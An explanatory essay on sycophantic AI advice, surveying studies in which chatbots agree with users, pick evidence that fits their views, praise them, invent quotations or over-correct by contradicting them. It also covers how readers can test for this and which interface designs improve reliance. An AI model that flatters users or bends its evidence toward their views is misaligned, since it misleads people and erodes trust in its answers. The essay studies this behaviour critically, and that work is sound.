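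Participants also trusted the sycophantic system more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A company that relies on such ratings would have reason to keep the sycophantic version, as OpenAI did in its trial of GPT-4o.

The experiments compared a system that took the user's side with one that did not, so the comparison alone cannot show whether the first made people surer or the second made them less sure. In the live conversations, greater conviction was not necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have been in the right. The results also concern intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

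### How a rational reader can be misled

Even a modest, careful reader can be misled by an agreeable adviser. If she mistakes what kind of source she has, she can reason correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

Suppose she is 60% sure that dark streets increase burglary. A chatbot agrees, and she treats this as independent advice that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should rise to

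0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%.

If the chatbot agrees again and she counts this as new evidence, her confidence rises to 96%. But if it would have agreed with whatever she believed, its agreement was no evidence at all, and she should have stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result using a model in which a user states a hypothesis and the system gives her examples of what she would see if it were true. She takes these examples for a fair sample of the world, so she tends to become more confident in her hypothesis, but on average users' beliefs move no closer to the truth.

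To see how both can happen, imagine 100 readers who are each 60% sure of a claim. Sixty ask about it as though it were true and 40 as though it were false, and the evidence they receive fits their question 80% of the time. Then 56 readers will see evidence for the claim and rise to 86%, while 44 will see evidence against it and fall to 27%. The average stays at 60% whether the claim is true or false. If the claim were false, an honest adviser that was right 80% of the time would leave 80 readers at 27% and 20 at 86%.

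Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a game in which GPT-5.1 showed them sets of three numbers and they had to guess the rule. The first set was 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. They learn little from seeing 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess, but 2, 8, 14 shows them that it is wrong. Participants made three guesses, and the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

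| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sets | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the chatbot with no special instructions were about as unlikely to find the rule as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Their confidence still rose by 5 points out of 100 over the three rounds, while it fell by 57 points among people who saw random sets. The difference between random sets and the default chatbot is large enough to be convincing, but the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain. The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the default one, which suggests readers should worry more about the evidence a system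 selects than about its compliments.

A model running a guessing game might offer another set of the same kind by default because that looks like the task, rather than to please anyone. Batista and Griffiths list this among the possible explanations. The effect on the player is the same either way. The game was also abstract and low-stakes, so the numbers may not carry over to political or medical beliefs.

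*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. A support group had documented almost 300 such cases, though this figure doesn't show how common they are among users.

In each simulation, the user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood. She expresses an opinion in every round, and the chatbot either reports a finding at random or, with a set probability, tells her whatever best supports that opinion. She updates her beliefs correctly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent findings, she became that sure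 half the time. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten made this outcome significantly more common.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to mention. In the simulations, 40% of findings supported the falsehood, and the chatbot chose from two findings in each round. The chance that at least one supported the falsehood was 64% (1 − 0.6²), so a user who leaned towards the falsehood would see genuine findings supporting it in nearly two-thirds of the sycophantic rounds. The same could happen to the resident if her chatbot searched the web and cited only real studies.

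Chandra and colleagues also report that users who know about sycophancy remain vulnerable, though less so. The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. If an undecided user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%. Most of the danger in the model comes from users misjudging the chatbot. But real people may not make full use of what they know. Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion. On the other hand, the simulated users had no source except the chatbot, while the resident can talk to her neighbours.

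### Confidence and extreme attitudes

Experiments on political conversations had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press. Participants stated their position and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to conditions.

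According to Batista and Griffiths's summary of the results, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic, and more often as "better than average". They judged the sycophantic responses to be higher in quality and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. PsyPost attributed people's enjoyment to the validation. The work had not yet been peer reviewed when the site covered it.

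People's inflated ratings of their own intelligence are the clearest sign of error, because a short chat about politics does not make anyone more intelligent. A change in political views is harder to call an error, because a person who moves from mild to strong support for gun control may have heard a good argument, and no test can establish that her first position was correct.

### When is agreement appropriate?

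Some of what looks like sycophancy is ordinary good advice. If the resident says that her town will save money on electricity by switching off its lights, the system should agree. If she asks for help with a speech in favour of keeping them on, it should write one. A system that always disagreed would be as uninformative as one that always agreed. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation in general advice is not always harmful, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues count strong criticism of a valid claim as a separate fault.

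A user's opinion can also be evidence. If a street-lighting engineer says a lamp will fail within a year, a system that revises its estimate is learning from her. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate this from sycophancy. They ask a model for its probabilities before and after it learns what the user thinks, then compare the change with the one Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and estimates that the user would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. Her endorsement should raise the model's estimate to 39%, so a rise to 70% would be sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths report that the models in this research moved too far towards users' beliefs.

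This test checks whether a model is consistent with its own estimates, which may be wrong. A model that greatly overrates what users know could pass while agreeing with almost anything. The test also applies only to claims that can be true or false, and much of what people want from a conversation doesn't involve such claims. A nurse who says she is frightened on her walk home is not making a claim about burglary rates. The system can take her fear seriously, and even count it as a reason to keep the path lit, while accurately describing the research on crime.

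## How can a reader detect an answer bent toward their own view?

If the chatbot tells the resident that dark streets invite burglary, as she has always believed, she can't tell from that answer alone whether it is sycophantic or right. She can find out more by asking again and changing only what the system knows about her opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines agreement as sycophantic if the model would not have given the same answer without the user's stated belief. The resident can run this test without knowing the right answer, so it works for questions like whether to switch off the lights.

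### Ways to run the test

The simplest version is to state opposite views. In one conversation the resident writes, "I'm in favour of switching off the street lights after midnight. Should the town do it?" In another she writes that she is against it and asks the same question. She keeps everything else the same, including any facts about the town. She asks for a yes or no before the explanation so that she can count the answers.

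Each version needs a fresh conversation, because telling a system to forget an opinion doesn't work well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers with this information differed from its answers without it by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The gap grew to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions partly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but they moved individual decisions further from those the model made without the information. Christian and Mazor report that such instructions also failed to overcome sycophancy.

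The resident should also ask a version of the question that states no view. Without it, she might see that her stated view changes the answer, but not whether the change comes from saying she is in favour, saying she is against, or both.

If a reader wants feedback on a speech she has written, she can present it once as her own and once as something a stranger sent to the council. She should leave out other details about the writer. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that AI feedback on student writing changed depending on what the model was told about the student. The model gave more praise to presumed high achievers and asked students with learning disabilities for shorter, easier writing.

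For a personal dispute, a reader can describe the conflict in the first person from each side, with the same facts in both accounts. If she has quarrelled with a neighbour whose security light shines into her bedroom, for example, she can write once as herself and once as the neighbour. If the system tells each narrator that the other person is at fault, at least one answer is wrong. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of how far models protect a user's self-image, used paired accounts like these and found that models could affirm both sides of a moral conflict.

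She can also describe the quarrel as one between Person A and Person B, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does with posts from a Reddit forum about disputes. However, a verdict can also change for reasons other than sycophancy. In one scenario from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a narrator questions a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers changed how the story was told, 24 of the 26 verdicts that changed went from clearing the narrator to blaming the narrator. Comparing two first-person accounts avoids part of this problem because both use the same point of view.

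*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) applies a similar idea to facts. Its prompts describe a bet on a factual question, either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends. The question has a correct answer, so the researchers can see whether a model favours the user's side when that side is wrong.

Finally, the resident can object without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A system that then drops a correct answer has given in to pressure, but the objection may also lead it to notice a real mistake. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an objection makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones, it loses eight right answers and gains twelve. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both kinds of change and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers. When the model has room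 to reason, even an uninformative objection can prompt useful corrections. The resident learns most from this test on questions where she knows the answer. As a bookkeeper, she could object to one right answer about tax and one wrong one.

### Counting the answers

Suppose the resident runs the street-light question ten times in each of three conditions, each time in a fresh conversation.

| What the user says | Answers backing the switch-off |
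|---|---|
| Favours it | 9 of 10 |
| Gives no view | 6 of 10 |
| Opposes it | 3 of 10 |

The share of answers backing the switch-off falls from 90% when she favours it to 30% when she opposes it. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so she needs to know how likely a gap of 60 percentage points is to arise by chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if her view made no difference. In that case, the 12 favourable answers in the first and last rows would be scattered at random among the 20 runs. Of the 125,970 ways to place them, 1,245 put nine or more in the ten runs where she favoured the switch-off, a chance of about 1%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

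The size of the shift is much less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 17 to 81 percentage points. The results also don't establish that both opinions matter. The p-value is 0.30 for nine in ten versus six in ten, and 0.37 for six in ten versus three in ten, so chance could easily explain either gap alone.

A single pair of answers proves little. If she asks once as a supporter of the switch-off and once as an opponent, a system that ignores her view and backs the switch-off 60% of the time will seem to agree with her both times in 24% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.4). A system that backs it 90% of the time for supporters and 30% for opponents will do so in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7). Seeing this pattern once therefore multiplies the odds that she has the second system rather than the first by only about 2.6. The second system would also fail to show the pattern in 37% of pairs,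 so one reassuring pair doesn't rule it out.

Five runs in each condition are usually too few. Even if an answer appears four times in one condition and once in the other, the p-value is 0.21. With ten runs in each, a gap of six answers is enough to bring the p-value below 0.05. Running twenty conversations is too tedious to do before every question, but it may be worth doing once for a system a reader relies on heavily.

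*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) turns the same comparison into a score. It divides the share of answers that give a chosen verdict when the user leans towards it by the share when the user leans away from it, then takes the base-10 logarithm. The resident's system would score log(0.9/0.3), or 0.48. A score of zero means the user's view made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to contradict the user.

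The researchers tested six models on 500 questions from each of three collections, changing only phrases such as "I think maybe" or "I'm certain". On moral disputes from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to giving a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain.

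A ratio can mislead, though. If the resident counted answers for keeping the lights on instead, the same thirty runs would give log(0.7/0.1), or 0.85. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, corresponds to a ratio of nearly a million. But Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, so the score probably means only that the model never chose one answer when the user leaned away from it. For a reader's own test, a shift in percentage points is easier to interpret.

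### Bias that a yes or no can hide

A system can give supporters and opponents the same conclusion but different evidence. It might cite the English and Welsh study to one group and the Washington study to the other, and describe both accurately. The resident can list the sources in each set of answers and look for any that appear mainly in one set. Together, the lists may also give her a fuller picture of the research than either one alone.

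Her opinion may have affected the search, the choice of sources or the way the system summarised them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), which examines systems that write long research reports, points out that a report can faithfully summarise the documents the system read and still differ from what the available evidence supports. The system may never have found a relevant document, may have found it and not read it, or may have stopped searching too soon, and the finished report doesn't show which of these happened.

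To separate these causes, she can paste the same sources into both conversations and tell the system to use only those. If the shift disappears, her opinion probably affected the search. If it remains, the problem is how the system uses the evidence. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) also keeps the evidence fixed. It gives models the findings of medical reviews on 368 treatment-condition pairs, with 11,776 questions worded either positively or negatively.

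The resident can check whether a leading question such as "Isn't it dangerous to leave our streets dark?" has bent the answer by also asking the opposite question, "Isn't it wasteful to light empty streets all night?" She can then ask neutrally what happened to crime and costs in towns that switched off their lights. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, leading questions usually moved answers less than statements or commands did. On contested debate questions, Google's small Gemma 3 model scored between 0.10 and 0.32 after a leading question, compared with 0.26 to 0.86 after a command such as "Consider that it's probably true".

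A premise placed before a neutral question can also bend the answer toward the reader's view. "Since darkness increases burglary, should we keep the lights on?" treats a disputed claim as settled. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models with biased questions, biased premises and both together, in fields including law, medicine and finance. A model could be accurate on each version and still change its answers between them. For example, a model that was right on 80% of questions in each of two versions might get a different 20% wrong each time, so up to 40% of its answers could switch between right and wrong.

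Softened criticism is harder to count. The resident can present her speech once as her own and once as a stranger's, ask each time for the three most serious flaws and a mark out of ten, and compare the answers. A kinder opening doesn't matter if the flaws and the mark are the same. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* uses a similar rule in its instructions for comparing verdicts, where a reply that begins with sympathy counts as the same if it still finds the same act wrong.

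Stored memory can influence an answer without any sign of it in the question. A memory system extracts short pieces of text from earlier conversations and adds those that seem relevant to the model's input (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026). *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles often increased agreement with the user, though not in Llama 4 Scout. The paper suggests that Llama may have been bad at building the profiles.

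A model's memory of the user may change the tone of its answer more than the verdict. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models judging Reddit disputes gave more emotional validation and hedged more when they had information about the user. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or change whom they held responsible.

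The resident can check for this by repeating the question with memory switched off, or from a friend's account. She should include any facts the system would otherwise have remembered, such as the hospital's late shift, because leaving them out could also change the answer. She could also borrow a test from *OP-Bench* (2026) and refer to something she never said. If she writes, "As I told you, I used to manage the town's lighting", a system with access to her earlier conversations should not confirm that she said so.

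### Pressure, information and over-correction

An answer should change when the resident supplies a relevant fact, such as the hospital staff's walk home along the unlit path, but not when she gives her opinion. She can test this by asking the question in four versions: for and against the switch-off, each with and without the fact.

Her opinion might be evidence, as an engineer's opinion about a failing lamp would be. *BASIL* allows for this by comparing the model's answers when it sees no opinion, an unnamed person's prediction, or the same prediction from the user. If the model changes its answer more when the prediction comes from the user, the extra change is the sign of sycophancy. The resident could imitate this by replacing "I think" with "someone at the meeting thinks". The comparison is imperfect because the system may guess that she is quoting someone she agrees with.

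In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's bare statement of a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. That is hard to square with treating opinions as evidence, since an expert's opinion should then move a model more than a beginner's. These are older models, so the rates are probably out of date.

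A system can also go wrong by disagreeing to seem independent. In the street-light test, this would reverse the shift. For example, the system might back the switch-off in three of ten runs when the resident favoured it and in nine of ten when she opposed it. A user who tried only the first condition might take the disagreement as a sign of honesty. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved somewhat like this on debate questions. When users sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, meaning it gave an answer less than half as often when the user endorsed it as when the user rejected it.

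Training against sycophancy can produce the same fault. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hesitant user who suggested the right answer. Models that had learned from examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% when it reasoned step by step, but it was poor at resisting wrong suggestions when it reasoned this way.

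A benchmark that counts only how often models give in would reward stubbornness. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most studies report a single rate of changed answers. Several newer benchmarks also measure whether models change their answers when they should. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests models with doubt, claimed authority and wrong suggestions, and also measures whether they accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separate answers that change after bare pushback from those that change after useful evidence. They find that methods for stopping models from giving in to bare pushback can also make them less responsive to useful evidence.

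### Which instructions reduce the bias?

People often recommend telling the system not to be sycophantic. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared this with turning the user's statement into a question. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and wrote ten versions of each as a statement, belief or conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

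Responses to questions scored close to zero. Responses to versions that weren't questions scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, and the score rose the more convinced the user sounded. The researchers then tried different ways of handling those versions. The table gives the estimates of sycophancy on a log-odds scale, where lower is better and zero has no special meaning.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
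|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model was under instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A second model turned it into a question, and the first saw only that | −0.55 |

The instruction helped, but hiding the opinion from the answering model worked best. Christian and Mazor likewise found that withholding biasing information from a model works better than having the model disregard it. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" had only a small effect.

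Questions score better partly because the graders checked whether answers agreed too much or avoided disagreement, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The advice still holds for readers, since removing the opinion is the aim, but a low score doesn't show that the answer is more accurate. The graders also disagreed with each other, and the choice of grader affected scores nearly as much as the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Ask Don't Tell*, adds that the prompts were artificial, had no clear factual answer and led to only a single reply.

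Bhalla and Gligorić found the plain instruction "Do not be sycophantic" less dependable. It made some models somewhat less sycophantic, but it made Llama 4 Scout more so and pushed others towards over-correction. It helped least when the user sounded most certain. Their alternative gave models ten worked examples of a five-step routine, which included considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, or without the user's assumption. Llama's score for moderately confident users fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under this routine, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, did so even more.

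The routine may work partly because it has models write more. Under the plain instruction, they had to answer with a single word, and *Room to Reconsider* suggests that a longer reply can change how a model responds to pressure. A score near zero shows only that opposite opinions produce similar answers on average. As Christian and Mazor found with race and gender, an instruction can reduce average bias while moving individual answers further from those the model would give without the information.

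Asking for criticism has a different weakness, because a system told to find faults will usually find some. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives an example of a more balanced instruction, which is to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". If the resident asks for the strongest objections to the switch-off, she should also ask for the strongest objections to keeping the lights on, because asking only for the first invites a bias against her view.

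For everyday use, the best-supported habit is to ask a neutral question before giving an opinion. The resident can start a new conversation with memory off and ask, "What does switching off street lights after midnight do to burglary?" She can include facts about the town but leave out which answer she hopes for. This removes the most obvious cue to her view, and it takes so little time that she can do it even when she has no time to run a test.

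### Answers that do not move

In the street-light test, a system that backed the switch-off in all thirty runs would show no effect from the resident's opinion, but it could still be wrong. It might, for example, have left out the Washington study every time. Similarly, when DeepSeek wrongly named Keir Starmer as prime minister in September 2026, it would presumably have given his supporters and opponents the same answer. Finding errors like that requires checking claims against their sources.

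The answer to the neutral question may also be wrong. Six answers in ten backed the switch-off when the resident gave no view, but that is only how the system answers without that cue. The evidence might favour the switch-off much more strongly, or not at all.

The test can also miss small shifts. If the system backed the switch-off in six of ten runs whichever opinion she gave, the result would still be compatible with a true shift of up to about 37 percentage points in either direction. To rule out a shift of more than 10 points, she would need nearly 200 runs for each opinion.

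## Which measures improve people's reliance on AI advice?

Few readers will run thirty conversations before they trust an answer. Researchers have therefore tested changes that companies could make for all users, such as adding sources, stating doubts or making people give their own answer first. Any change can affect how often people accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, and can easily improve one while worsening the other.

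Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 questions, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, they accept 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and are no better at telling them apart. A study that measured only over-reliance would show that it fell by a quarter, but people rejected eighteen more right answers to avoid two errors. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

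### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both effects. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how often their final answer was right.

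| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

With no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong and the false answer often sounded more plausible. Comparing the rows is more informative. Explanations made people more willing to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

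The design that best prevents over-reliance may not produce the most right answers, because which design is best depends on how accurate the system is. If people behaved as they did in the experiment but the system was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both sources and explanations, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with the bare answer. On the same assumption, sources alone would beat the combination only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. People might well behave differently with a more accurate system, which the experiment did not test.

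Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on at least one for every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because those who did were more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant links might have made Theta look more trustworthy without helping anyone catch its mistakes.

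Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether noticing one would also lead people to reject a right answer with a mistaken detail.

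### When does an explanation help?

The idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easy to check comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will skip it and accept the answer.

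In five experiments, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the system also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the mistake. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. It also made people's final answers more accurate there, so they do not seem to have simply rejected more advice overall.

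Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze was tedious. When the system used blue for the part of the route beyond the wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

Errors in an AI synthesis are rarely as easy to see as a route that goes through a wall. If the resident reads a fluent paragraph that misstates the research on burglary, nothing in the paragraph shows her where it is wrong. This may be why the explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues mostly increased agreement. The closest equivalent to the highlighted route is the exact passage from a study, shown next to the claim it is supposed to support.

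### Stated doubts, coloured quotations and disclaimers

A system can also say when it is unsure. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park for a 2025 workshop, tested whether this makes people check answers. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each answer came with a link to either a supporting source or an unrelated page. Participants opened the link 70% of the time when the answer expressed doubt and 30% when it did not. Expressing doubt reduced acceptance of the answers from 60% to 50% when the link was unrelated, and from 63% to 57% when it was supporting.

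The increase in checking is large, but the study had only six participants. Each combination covered 60 answers, so the difference between the two falls in acceptance amounts to two answers. The averages are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about six in ten with a matching one, although they had presumably not seen whether the citation matched.

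Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers correct but did not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Their results therefore cannot show whether expressing doubt improved reliance, because an answer with an unrelated citation may still be right. They also spread the expressions of doubt evenly across right and wrong answers, so the doubt could help people only by prompting them to check.

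A more specific warning marks the doubtful passage. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. In one version, software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the assistant had made up. They did not check the green ones in the same way, so the number of faults the software missed is unknown.

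Xu and colleagues report that participants hovered over citations six times as often with the coloured version, but this exaggerates the effect. Of the 555 hovers in that version, 525 were over the coloured quotations, and hovering over quotations did nothing in the ordinary version. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened slightly more source documents with the coloured version, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Better evidence that the colours directed attention is that each doubtful quotation received nearly four times as many hovers as each green one. Participants also trusted the coloured version more, but it is hard to say whether that trust was deserved, because the study did not measure whether participants kept the false quotations out of their scripts.

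General disclaimers help less. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment on three changes to a model's advice: adding a disclaimer about the limits of language models, highlighting uncertain words, and implying the conclusion without stating it. According to the paper, a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over long use. Because the same disclaimer appears under every answer, it can improve reliance only by making people check the answers.

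### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, to AI advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. The researchers tried three versions, in which participants answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it.

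The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system found the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares the three forcing designs, taken together, with designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
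|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist wrong advice, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI system. Their overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the system was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% with immediate advice to 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the forcing functions as having reduced reliance on correct advice. On the complete decision, which included the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

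The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first. The resident could still write down her view before asking about the street lights, to see afterwards whether the AI answer had changed it, though she may have no view to write down on sleep or breast cancer. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, but it helped both groups by a similar amount on the easier choice of which ingredient to remove.

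### Tone, habits and training

The tone of an answer can affect reliance too. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Some people got a neutral chatbot, while others got one that gave the same information with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to say more. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

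The chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked its answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm. The paper treats this as evidence that warmth specifically increases over-reliance. However, warmth also raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by a factor of 1.9, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all answers, the effect on agreement was smaller and also not significant. Warmth may therefore make people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, but even for that the evidence is weak.

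Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Merely making checking possible may therefore do little for the people who most need it, because they are the least inclined to check.

Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other AI tools, because people who did this more often also gave more correct answers. However, people did no better on questions where they consulted other tools more than they usually did. Careful people may be more likely both to use several tools and to answer correctly. But people may also have saved the extra checks for the hardest questions, which would hide a benefit.

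The study gives some reason to think training could help. Participants who reported knowing more about AI and chatbots were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, and not clearly less often when it was right. They did not check more, so they may have been better at judging what they found. But the researchers measured this knowledge and did not teach it, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

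Other evidence on training is less encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, steps doctors take while making a decision improve diagnosis more than lessons about bias do. In the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompts did worse on the case GPT-4 got wrong than people given GPT-4 alone. That introduction taught people to use the system, and a course on spotting its mistakes might work better. To find out, researchers would need to assign people to the course at random and later test them with both right and wrong advice.

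### What could replace feedback?

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became warier of a bad adviser only if they learned the right answers. It is hard to give users of AI syntheses this feedback. Nobody can look up whether a town should switch off its lights, since the accounts will show the savings but not the effect on burglary. An answer may also leave out an important study even though every sentence in it is right, so marking the whole answer "right" or "wrong" would teach the resident little.

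Published error rates for each field could partly fill this gap. Suppose independent specialists check 200 of a system's recent claims about crime and find that the sources do not support 24 of them. The system could display this 12% error rate beside its paragraph on burglary, with a likely range of about 8% to 17%. If the rate for energy were lower, the resident could then trust the burglary paragraph less than the one on energy costs.

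An organisation could also audit the answers its own staff receive. If a council had specialists check one answer in fifty, chosen at random, an employee who asked ten questions a week would have about ten answers checked a year, too few to learn much from. Pooling the results from a hundred such employees would give the council about a thousand.

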